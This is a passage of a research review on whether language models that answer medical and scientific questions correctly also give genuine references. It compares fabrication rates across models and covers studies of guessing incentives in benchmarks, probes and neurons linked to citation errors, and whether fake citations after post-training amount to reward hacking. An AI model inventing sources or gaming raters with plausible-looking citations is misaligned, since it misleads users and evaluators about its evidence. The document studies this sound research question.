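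The whole-examination format probably added citation errors unrelated to knowledge of gum disease. GPT-5 answered the same questions in both formats, but 52% of its citations were invalid when it answered them all in one output, compared with 32% when it answered them one at a time. If writing hundreds of answers and citations at once caused citation errors more or less at random, those errors would have hidden part of any association between correct answers and genuine references.

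In the whole-examination format, the odds of a correct answer fell by 0.3% with each question, which compounds to a drop of roughly 60% between the first question and the last. If citations also got worse towards the end, wrong answers and invalid citations would have clustered there and raised the odds ratio, which was still below 1. The decline in accuracy may partly reflect subject matter, since diagnosis and therapy, on which the models did worst overall, come late in the examination.

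Another difference is that every answer in the orthopaedic sample had a reference, while 69 of the 331 answers in the whole-examination format had no citation that the evaluator scored. The regression left out nearly all of those 69. If GPT-5 tended to omit the citation when it had the least information about a subject, the regression excluded the answers most likely to show a link.

Each study relied on one person to judge the references, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have agreed. The results for books suggest that the two reviewers worked differently. In orthopaedics, textbooks were among the most reliable sources, and 2 of 20 failed. On gum disease, GPT-5's references to books did worse than its references to articles, and in the whole-examination format the evaluator could fully verify only 36% of books compared with 62% of articles. The orthopaedic reviewer had librarians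 to find textbooks, whereas Dhaimade and Henderson classed inaccessible sources as critically wrong, so a real book that the evaluator could not obtain may have counted as a failure.

Knowing which answers were right could also have influenced the grading. The orthopaedic reviewer checked references without seeing which answers were correct, but an orthopaedic specialist would recognise some mistakes anyway. The reviewer also compared GPT-5's explanations with the official ones, which normally make the right answer obvious. A reviewer who suspects that an answer is wrong may judge its reference more strictly, which would strengthen the association. Dhaimade and Henderson do not mention blinding in their methods.

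Web search may also have affected the results, since neither paper reports whether it was on. Dhaimade and Henderson describe the models as relying on what they learned in training, but they prompted the models to use all "sources available to you". If a chatbot searched only for hard questions, it could have given real references with some of its least certain answers, which would weaken the association between accuracy and genuine references. But a search that found the right paper could also have corrected the answer, which would strengthen the association.

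The differences in judging support and the questions that named a study are the most plausible explanations, because each gives a specific reason for the association to be stronger in orthopaedics. No one has tested either. To test them directly, researchers could ask one model the same questions in separate chats with search off, and have two blinded reviewers record separately whether each reference exists and whether it supports the answer.

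### Evidence from other medical questions

Other studies scored both answers and references but published only separate totals. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots 21 questions about how common certain diseases are in the United States. They asked each chatbot every question twice, in October and November 2023, and accepted answers within 10% of the correct figure.

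ChatGPT-4 gave an accurate figure in 32 of 42 responses. Its 52 references came from 20 different sources. All of these sources were real, so checking whether a reference existed could not have helped a reader spot the ten responses without an accurate figure.

Zhu and colleagues also judged whether each reference held enough information to answer the question, and only 27 of ChatGPT-4's 52 did. At least 5 of the 32 accurate responses therefore had no such reference, even if each of the 27 belonged to a different accurate response.

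The gap was larger for Google's chatbot Bard, which could use the internet. It was accurate in 21 of 42 responses, but only 10 of its 109 references contained the answer, so at least 11 accurate responses had no reference containing the answer. When asked how many Americans had high blood pressure in 2019, Bard cited a real page from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that describes the condition but does not address the question.

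Genuine references can also accompany dangerous advice. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) put ten questions from parents to five chatbots in April 2025. The questions were about surgery for hypospadias, a condition in which a boy is born with the opening of the urethra in the wrong place. Two reviewers checked the references, and eight clinicians separately rated each answer for safety.

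One of the five was OpenEvidence, a specialised medical system, and the reviewers could verify every reference it gave. But the clinicians gave its answers five of the study's nine "severe" safety ratings. Kang and colleagues measured safety rather than accuracy, and an accurate answer can be unsafe if it leaves out a warning. Still, a parent who checked only whether the references were real would have found nothing wrong with those answers.

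All of these studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, but later models still invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models released in 2026 gave a fabricated reference in 35% of their responses and a reference correct in every checked detail in 32%. Across all 26 models, the fabrication rate ranged from 10% to 98%. The models were asked only to produce references, not to answer exam questions, so these results don't show whether the newer models invent fewer references when they answer correctly.

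## Do models that answer more accurately invent fewer references?

Four studies that compared models on both answers and references disagree. On gum disease, the model with the most correct answers also had the fewest invalid citations. On rosacea, a skin condition, the least accurate model seems to have invented the fewest references. The same model was also the least accurate on scabies, but there it invented the most. In a study of environmental assessment, models with no fabricated citations were no more accurate than the others. Larger studies have found wide differences in fabrication rates between models, but they did not measure answer accuracy.

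### The gum disease examination

Dhaimade and Henderson found no link between correct answers and valid citations within either model they tested, but in the overall results, higher accuracy went with a lower share of invalid citations. When GPT-5 received the whole examination at once, it got 78% of the questions right and 52% of its citations were invalid. When it received one question at a time, it got 84% right and 32% of its citations were invalid. Claude Sonnet 4 got 87% right, and 6% of its citations were invalid.

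Both findings can be true, because models can differ in how often their citations are valid even if, within each model, citations are no more likely to be valid when the answer is right. Suppose that GPT-5's citations in the whole-examination format were valid 48% of the time for right and wrong answers alike, and Claude's 94% of the time. Pooling the two models' answers would then create an association that neither model has, because Claude supplies more of the correct answers and more of the valid citations. About 75% of the correct answers in the pool would have valid citations, compared with 68% of the wrong ones, an odds ratio of about 1.4.

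The matching order is weak evidence of an association across models. Three results can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six. A perfect match would be statistically significant only with at least five models, and these three results come from two, because GPT-5 appears twice.

It is also uncertain which model answers more accurately. With questions asked one at a time, Claude got 287 of 331 right and GPT-5 got 279, a gap that chance could easily produce. GPT-5's improvement between the two formats wasn't significant either. But the differences in how well the models cited are much too large to be chance.

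### Rosacea, scabies and environmental assessment

Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) compared three chatbots' answers about rosacea. In December 2025, with web search off, they gave each chatbot the same 20 patient questions from Quora. A dermatologist scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which chatbot had written it. After each answer, the researchers asked the chatbot for full details of "the specific external references used" and searched for each one in PubMed and Google Scholar.

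Three of the same researchers worked on *Can Artificial Intelligence Support Patient Education in Scabies?*, which used the same follow-up question and almost the same method.

The fourth study concerns life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models without search on 22 tasks, some of which asked for citations. Seventeen practitioners rated the answers from 1 to 4 for scientific accuracy.

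| Topic | Model | Answer accuracy | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum disease | Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% correct | 6% invalid |
| Gum disease | GPT-5, one question at a time | 84% correct | 32% invalid |
| Gum disease | GPT-5, whole examination at once | 78% correct | 52% invalid |
| Rosacea | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.40 out of 5 | 10% to 58% fabricated, depending on the answer |
| Rosacea | ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.35 out of 5 | 18% to 50% fabricated, depending on the answer |
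| Rosacea | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.90 out of 5 | About 2% fabricated; no references for 14 of 20 questions |
| Scabies | DeepSeek | 5.00 out of 5 | Fake references in 2 of 17 answers that had references |
| Scabies | ChatGPT-5.2 | 4.60 out of 5 | No fake references in 20 answers |
| Scabies | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.35 out of 5 | Fake references in at least 6 of 10 answers that had references |
| Life-cycle assessment | GPT-4.1 | 2.81 out of 4 | None fabricated |
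| Life-cycle assessment | Nova Premier | 2.56 out of 4 | None fabricated |
| Life-cycle assessment | Mistral Large | 2.31 out of 4 | None fabricated |
| Life-cycle assessment | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.25 out of 4 | None fabricated |
| Life-cycle assessment | Seven other models | 2.11 to 2.83 out of 4 | Up to 40% fabricated |

The last column mixes several measures, and the "invalid" and "fake" references include some real papers with wrong details, so models can be compared safely only within a topic.

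In the rosacea study, Claude was clearly the least accurate of the three chatbots. It gave 43 references, and only one answer contained a fabrication, at a rate of 12.5%. That probably means one of that answer's eight references was fabricated, or about 2% of all 43. ChatGPT gave 152 references and DeepSeek 103. Uçar and colleagues describe both of their fabrication rates as higher than Claude's but publish only the range for individual answers, so the size of the gap is unknown.

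According to the scabies paper's abstract, DeepSeek had the higher rates of fake references, but in the paper's statistical test Claude did worse. The test ranks the chatbots on each of the nine questions for which all three gave references, with a higher rank meaning more fake references. The published average ranks are 2.67 for Claude, 1.72 for DeepSeek and 1.61 for ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT had no fake references, only one pattern fits these averages: Claude had them on six of the nine questions and DeepSeek on one. This pattern also gives exactly the published test statistic of 11.474. The abstract is therefore wrong, and Claude, the least accurate chatbot, had fake references most often.

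Claude was the least accurate chatbot in both skin studies, but it gave fabricated references in one of six answers on rosacea and fake ones in at least six of ten on scabies. ChatGPT-5.2 fabricated references in several answers on rosacea but in none on scabies. The researchers collected both sets of answers within four days of each other, and the same nursing specialist checked the references. The wider definition of a fake reference may have raised Claude's count on scabies, but it can't explain why ChatGPT's fell to zero. Web search might explain that drop, because the scabies paper does not state whether it was off. A comparison of three chatbots on 20 questions can evidently give opposite results for two skin diseases.

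The life-cycle study covers more models but shows no sign of an association between accuracy and fabricated citations. The four models that Donaldson and colleagues name as having no fabricated citations have an average accuracy score of 2.48, and so do the other seven. Those seven include both the most accurate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the least accurate, Gemma 3. The comparison is rough because the accuracy scores cover all the tasks, while the citations come from only some of them. The practitioners also checked few citations for some models, and Donaldson and colleagues conclude only that the four models' true fabrication rates are probably below about 10%.

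### Differences between 26 models

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* shows much more clearly how fabrication varies. The researchers took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it, with a PubMed number or DOI. In 50 of the passages, the published reference was itself fabricated. All the models answered from memory, and the researchers searched for every title in four indexes.

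Of the 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that the researchers could not find. Another 31% named a real paper with a working identifier, which the researchers call a verifiable reference, and 12% named a real paper without one. In the remaining 2%, the model declined. The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral.

For each developer with several model sizes in the study, the smallest model gave verifiable references least often. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them in 13% of responses and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 35%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave them in 2% and the larger Llama 4 Maverick in 37%.

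Larger models also usually answer more questions correctly, so size alone could produce an association between accuracy and genuine references across models. But the Llama 4 models show that assuming such an association is risky. In the life-cycle study, the practitioners rated Scout's answers more accurate than Maverick's (2.75 against 2.38), although this difference could be due to chance.

Models that find real papers equally often can still describe them very differently. The researchers counted an author list as correct only if every name given matched the real list in order, though they allowed models to shorten the list with "et al."

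| Model | Verifiable references, as a share of responses | Correct author list, as a share of verifiable references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.4% | 21.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about as often as Claude Opus 4.6. But more than half of all its responses named a real paper with the wrong authors, compared with about one in six for Opus 4.6. The usual mistake was to give the right first author and invent the others. Journals and years were much more reliable, and were correct in at least 95% of verifiable references across all models.

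The two Claude models would therefore score equally in a study that checks only whether the paper exists, but Sonnet 4.5 would score far worse in one that counts any error as a hallucination. Someone who searches for the title would find the paper in either case, but copying the reference into a manuscript would often credit people who didn't write it.

The ranking of models can also change with the subject. Seifi and Seyfi asked three models for ten references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes. Grok-4 had the highest fabrication rate overall, yet all ten of its references on dangerously raised pressure in the skull were accurate. GPT-5.3 had a lower rate overall but invented seven of its ten references on that topic. Grok-4 invented nine of its ten references on monitoring the injured brain, while GPT-5.3 invented six and DeepSeek-V3 none. Ten references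 per topic is a small sample, but the differences are large enough that a test on one narrow subject may put the models in the wrong order.

### Newer models are not always better

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) compared older and newer models from the same developer. He asked ten small and medium-sized models for lists of important or recent papers in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked 69,557 references against three databases.

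The share of references that Naser classed as hallucinated fell by 33.9 percentage points from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, but rose by 8.0 points from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5.

These figures overstate how often the models invented papers. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and classed anything below 80 as hallucinated. He then had another model check a sample by searching the web. Of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 turned out to be real. A cut-off of 65 therefore comes closer to measuring fabrication.

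| Model | References scoring below 80 | References scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

With the lower cut-off, OpenAI's improvement shrinks to 7.4 points and Anthropic's decline to 3.6. Most of the apparent gain from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini came from describing real papers more accurately rather than inventing fewer references. Even the lower cut-off counts some real papers as fabricated, since 8 of the 75 references below it that Naser checked also existed.

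Naser concludes from the difference between the two developers that a model's general ability doesn't by itself make its citations accurate. He did not test how well the models answered questions, so his conclusion depends on the assumption that Haiku 4.5 is otherwise the more capable of the two Haiku models. He also left out the largest models and those built for extended reasoning.

Naser did find the same effect of size as the 26-model study. With the cut-off at 65, the rate fell from 18.0% for Llama 4 Scout to 11.8% for the larger Maverick, and from 17.8% for GPT-5-nano to 9.3% for the larger GPT-5-mini. Scout's rate is far lower than its results in the 26-model study suggest, probably because Naser let the models choose which papers to list. A model can fill such a list with famous papers, but filling a gap in a specific passage may require an obscure one.

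In the 26-model study, the five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35% of their responses, compared with 55% for the whole set. The researchers caution that newer models may do better partly because their training data includes more recent papers. The newest model they tested came out in May 2026.

### When a model declines to give a reference

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests, saying it could not supply reliable details. Fabricated references made up 10.2% of all its responses but 21.3% of the references it gave (10.2 divided by 47.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of requests and fabricated references for 13.0%. The table shows the expected results of 100 requests to each model.

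| Result of 100 requests | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52 | Fewer than 3 |
| Fabricated reference | 10 | 13 |
| Real paper | 38 | At least 84 |
| Fabricated share of references given | 21% | About 13% |

Opus 4.8 would give someone slightly fewer invented references in total, but any single reference from Sonnet 4.5 would be more likely to exist, and Sonnet 4.5 would supply more than twice as many real papers. Which model is safer depends on whether the person checks the references. If they check every one, they lose little time on Sonnet 4.5's three extra invented references and gain dozens of real papers. If they check none, a refusal at least gives them no false reference to copy.

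To compare the models fairly, we would also need to know which passages Opus 4.8 declined. If it declined mostly the hard ones, its 21% comes from easier passages and makes it look even better than it should. If it declined more or less at random, the refusals reduced the number of references but did little else to prevent fabrication.

The wording of a request can change how often a model declines to give references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined when asked to fill a gap in a passage, but it gave no references for 14 of the 20 rosacea questions and 10 of the 20 scabies questions. In those two studies, the researchers asked for the external references that the chatbot had used. A chatbot answering from memory has not used any, so declining was accurate, and the chatbots that gave a full list each time falsely implied that they had consulted sources.

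A model can also hold back by listing fewer papers. Naser told every model to list at least eight papers and to cite only those it was confident existed. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, of which 3,149 matched a real paper at the stricter cut-off. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 8,471, of which 6,023 matched. Its hallucination rate was more than twice as high as GPT-5-mini's (28.9% against 11.4%), but it listed almost twice as many real papers.

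A model's willingness to decline can change how often it fabricates references without changing its answer accuracy, because exams normally don't penalize guessing. Imagine two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and can each recall a real source for 60 of them. One invents a reference for each of the other 40 questions, while the other invents 10 and declines to give the remaining 30. They have the same accuracy and knowledge of the literature, but the first fabricates 40% of its references and the second fabricates 10 of 70, or 14%.

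## Why can a model give the right answer and invent its source?

A model can learn a fact without learning which paper established it. Textbooks, patient leaflets, news articles and exam guides all state that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, mostly without giving a source, so the model sees the same fact many times in different words. A reference to a particular scurvy trial appears in far fewer places, and the model has to reproduce it almost word for word to cite the trial correctly.

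A correct answer can also be worded in dozens of ways, such as "scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C", but a paper has only one title. If a model had a 95% chance of choosing each word correctly, it would get a 12-word title entirely right only 54% of the time (0.95 to the power of 12). In real models the chance of error varies more, since they usually reproduce famous titles in full. But each new word depends on the words before it, so one wrong word can lead the model to write the title of a paper that doesn't exist.

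Guessing helps with answers much more than with references. A blind guess is sometimes right on a multiple-choice question, but it will almost never match the title, authors and year of a real paper. A guess is more likely to match a real source when the title is short and standard, like those of the Wikipedia pages ChatGPT cited in the crop study.

### Why training favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models guess at facts like these. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, universities and years. None got the title or the year right.

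Their proof starts from a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so a researcher can use it as a sorter by calling every statement above some cut-off valid. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors. For questions with *C* possible responses, only one of them correct, and no option to abstain, they prove that

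error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/*C*) × *m*

where *m* is the lowest share of statements that a model of that design could sort wrongly, in an equal mix of valid and invalid ones. If the model cannot tell them apart at all, *m* is one half. With five options, the error rate is then at least 2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 80%, which is what blind guessing would give. With a million possible responses it is almost 100%. A request for a reference is closer to the second case.

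Sorting is easy when facts follow a pattern, as in spelling and grammar, but a model has to learn each birthday individually. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has never seen by using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In this method, the share of observations that have occurred only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts this with country capitals, which appear repeatedly and which models rarely get wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should be more likely to give a correct reference for a famous paper than for one that others have cited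 only twice.

The model could still say "I don't know", so ignorance alone doesn't explain fabrication. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the other gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three-quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

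They propose telling the model how many points it loses for a wrong answer. If it loses three, guessing raises its expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. To test the idea, they had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered the models' scores under ordinary marking. When the instructions stated how abstentions would be scored, the same method raised the scores, so developers would have a reason to adopt it.

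The ten tests score answers, code or compliance with instructions, and none tests references. A developer who trains a model to do well on them has a reason to improve its answers but little reason to check its sources. That could help explain why answers improve faster than references. However, Kalai and colleagues did not measure references, and nobody has shown that changing these tests would reduce fabricated references.

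### References on less-studied subjects

If repetition in the training text matters, models should invent more references on subjects with a smaller literature. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in June 2025 (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They asked it for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other on digital treatments. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance.

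| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o also described real papers less accurately when the disorder was less studied. Among the references that existed, 64% of those on depression were free of errors, compared with 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder.

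GPT-4o fabricated a much higher share of its references on the narrower topic, digital treatments, for binge eating disorder (46% against 17%), but not for body dysmorphic disorder. For the latter, it gave only 17 references on digital treatments, although Linardon and colleagues had asked for at least 20. It may have left out some that it would otherwise have invented.

These references come from only six reviews. References in the same review are not independent, so the gap between disorders is less certain than it would be with 176 independent references. Asking for at least 20 references may also have widened the gap, because a model soon runs out of real papers when the literature is small. Linardon and colleagues did not check whether the reviews' claims were accurate, so we don't know whether GPT-4o was also less accurate about the less-studied disorders.

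### Errors in separate parts of a reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a reference models get wrong. They asked nine open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, for references on 50 computer science topics, and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI of about 108,000 references.

Authors were the hardest part of a reference for every model to get right. When Chen and colleagues asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3% to 13% of references and the title in 11% to 40%. A wrong title is more likely than a wrong author to mean that the paper doesn't exist, since a reference with a wrong author is often still genuine.

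Familiarity seems to matter here too. Title accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model Chen and colleagues studied most closely, ranged from almost 0% on some topics to over 90% on others. Across all models, the first two references in a list were more accurate than the rest. Mistral's model got 53% of titles right in lists of five but 34% in lists of 15. We would expect this if models list the best-known papers first and then guess.

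The figures for DOIs are harder to trust. The Qwen model supposedly got 53.5% of DOIs right but only 40.2% of titles, which would mean that at least 13% of its references had a correct DOI beside a wrong title. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had memorised many identifiers. But their checker, which looked up each DOI first, may have counted some DOIs as correct even though they led to a different paper.

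Chen and colleagues tested whether the errors have a common cause inside the model by training probes, simple statistical programs that read a model's internal activity. They measured each probe by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes trained on one part of the reference scored 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A probe that could detect wrong authors was therefore almost no use for detecting wrong titles. The signals overlapped more in Mistral's model, so the separation may depend on the model.

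They then looked for individual neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, whose activity consistently predicted errors in a reference. Out of about 1.8 million neurons in the Qwen model, they picked out 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. They changed the activity of each group and had the model write new references.

| Part of the reference | Normal accuracy | Its neurons amplified four times | Its neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off |
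|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons help to cause the errors, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy for every part of a reference, but they did not test whether amplifying random neurons might also have reduced it. Switching the neurons off clearly raised accuracy only for titles and authors, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covered about 100 references, so the gain of 6.5 percentage points for titles amounts to six or seven references and could be chance. The advantage over switching off random neurons was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

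The probe results are more useful for explaining why a correct answer can come with an invented reference. If a model can get one part of a reference right and another wrong for different internal reasons, it could plausibly do the same with an answer and its reference. Chen and colleagues did not test answers, and all their topics were in computer science.

### What changes after post-training

Before post-training, a model is called a base model. It continues text and often ignores instructions, including requests for references. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered the predictions and methods, then measured fabrication before and after post-training.

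The 900 questions covered US federal court cases, medicine and other scientific research. A third were about well-known works, a third about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third about works that do not exist. Naboulsi tested twelve open models, consisting of three base models and three later training stages of each. The first stage trains the model to imitate example answers, the second trains it on which answers people prefer, and the third produces the released version. Every model answered every question with four different prompts, giving 43,200 answers.

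Base models fabricated a reference in an estimated 4.8% of their answers to the questions about obscure but real works, compared with 56.7% for the released versions. Including three more models changed these estimates to 8.1% and 44.8%.

Much of this increase occurred because base models rarely gave references. Across all the questions, the original three gave them in about 15% of their answers, so their fabrication rate could not have been higher than that. Post-trained models gave references in about 74% of answers. From Naboulsi's counts, we can calculate that 53% to 58% of the post-trained answers with references included a fabricated one. For the base models, that share could be anywhere from about 30% to 100%. Post-training led the models to give more references, but these figures don't show that it made each reference less reliable.

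Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They required every model to produce a fixed number of references in a fixed format, so the models could not differ in how often they cited. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 32.5% of titles right in lists of 15, and the post-trained version 34.4%. That is only one pair of models, though, and Naboulsi found that another Qwen base model behaved more like a post-trained one.

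Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations.

| Prompt | Base models: answers with a fabricated reference | Post-trained models: answers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Question and request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |
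| Change in percentage points | −8.3 | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Base models mostly stopped citing anything, so the fall in their rate doesn't mean they were being careful. But the rate for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, one of three models Naboulsi added later, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. With all three included, the gap between base and post-trained models was 41.5 points.

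Longer answers have more room for references, so a third prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated references in about 45% of those answers, compared with 74% when they were asked for citations. Length therefore explains only part of the increase.

The number of references also explains some of the difference between base and post-trained models. Naboulsi counted an answer as fabricated if it had even one invented reference. If each reference has an independent 40% chance of being invented, an answer with one reference has a 40% chance of being counted as fabricated, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. In the analysis of all fifteen models, the odds ratio comparing base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28 after Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references.

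The exact percentages are also uncertain because another language model, with web search, judged most of the references. Naboulsi checked 60 references that this model had labeled fabricated and found that 12 were not. Such errors affect the rates more than they affect the difference between prompts, which appeared in law, medicine and science.

### Reward or instruction-following?

Naboulsi set out to test whether fabricated references are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure but fails at what it is supposed to measure. People who compare two answers during post-training may prefer the one with sources and never look them up. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues more generally that human raters often favour confident, fluent answers, so training on their preferences can reward a model for inventing something plausible rather than admitting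 it doesn't know.

To see whether a careless judge would reward fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple program to tell post-trained answers from base ones using only surface features of their references, such as their number and whether the author names looked plausible. It picked the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs from a model family it had not seen. When both answers had the same number of references, the figure dropped to 52%, with most pairs tied. A judge that rewards references without checking them would therefore favour the post-trained models, mainly because they cite more. But the program played no part in training the models, so the experiment shows only that such a reward could exist.

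Naboulsi predicted that if reward were the cause, fabrication would rise most steeply with post-training for obscure but real works, because a model is unlikely to recall the right reference but can still produce a convincing one. Instead, the rise for these works was about as steep as for well-known works among the twelve models (odds ratio per stage 1.09, interval 0.98 to 1.21) and slightly less steep among the fifteen (0.93, interval 0.86 to 1.01). The larger set had an 83% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, before correction for multiple tests.

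Alternatively, post-trained models may simply be following instructions. When asked for two references, they write two, and many are invented because the models have no way to look anything up. This explanation doesn't require any reward for fooling people. Naboulsi considers both explanations possible and concludes that the study cannot distinguish between them.

The timing of the increase seems to fit instruction-following better than reward. The odds of a fabricated reference were already 10 times higher than in base models after the first stage, when the models had only imitated example answers. They were 17 times higher than in base models after the second stage, which trained the models on which answers people prefer, and rose no further in the released versions. Most of the increase therefore came before preference training. This doesn't rule out a role for reward, because developers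 may choose example answers that look well sourced, and the odds rose again in the second stage. To settle the question, a researcher would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, for instance by penalising references that don't exist.

Under either explanation, a model can learn to present an answer with sources without learning more of the literature. One experiment suggests that a model also represents invented references differently from false statements. Naboulsi trained a probe to recognise false statements in an 8-billion-parameter model, which it did with an AUC of 0.95. The same probe scored 0.43 on references, no better than chance. A second probe, trained on references, distinguished fabricated from real ones with an AUC of 0.89. The first probe may have failed partly because a reference is laid out differently from a sentence, and Naboulsi tested only this one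 small model, in compressed form.

### How familiarity alone creates an association

Even if a model recalls answers and references separately, correct answers and genuine references can be correlated because both are easier to produce on familiar topics. In a hypothetical set of 200 questions, half are on familiar topics and half on obscure ones. On familiar topics, the model answers 90% correctly and gives genuine references for 80%. On obscure topics, the figures are 60% and 30%. Within each group, a correct answer is no more likely than a wrong one to have a genuine reference.

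| | Familiar topics | Obscure topics | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, genuine reference | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Correct, no genuine reference | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Wrong, genuine reference | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong, no genuine reference | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Share of correct answers with a genuine reference | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of wrong answers with a genuine reference | 80% | 30% | 40% |

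Over all 200 questions, 60% of correct answers have a genuine reference, compared with 40% of wrong ones, an odds ratio of 2.25. This is because most correct answers are on familiar topics and most wrong answers are on obscure ones. A genuine reference suggests that the topic is probably familiar, which makes the answer more likely to be right. But on familiar topics, 90% of answers are correct with or without a genuine reference, so a reader who already knows the topic is familiar learns nothing more about the answer's accuracy from the reference.

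The size of the gap follows from a short calculation. Let *s* be the share of questions on familiar topics, *a*₁ and *a*₂ the accuracy on familiar and obscure topics, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ the shares of genuine references. If *A* is the overall accuracy, the gap between correct and wrong answers is

*s*(1 − *s*) × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) × (*g*₁ − *g*₂) ÷ [*A*(1 − *A*)]

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.75 × 0.25), or 0.2, which matches the 20 points between 60% and 40%. The gap is zero if any factor in the numerator is zero, which happens when all the topics are equally familiar, when the model is equally accurate on both kinds, or when its references are equally reliable on both. The table shows the result for other invented figures, always with half the questions in each group.

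| First half of the questions | Second half of the questions | Correct answers with a genuine reference | Wrong answers with a genuine reference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 80% genuine | 60% correct, 30% genuine | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |
| 95% correct, 80% genuine | 40% correct, 5% genuine | 58% | 11% | 11.3 |
| 99% correct, 80% genuine | 95% correct, 30% genuine | 56% | 38% | 2.0 |
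| 75% correct, 80% genuine | 75% correct, 30% genuine | 55% | 55% | 1.0 |
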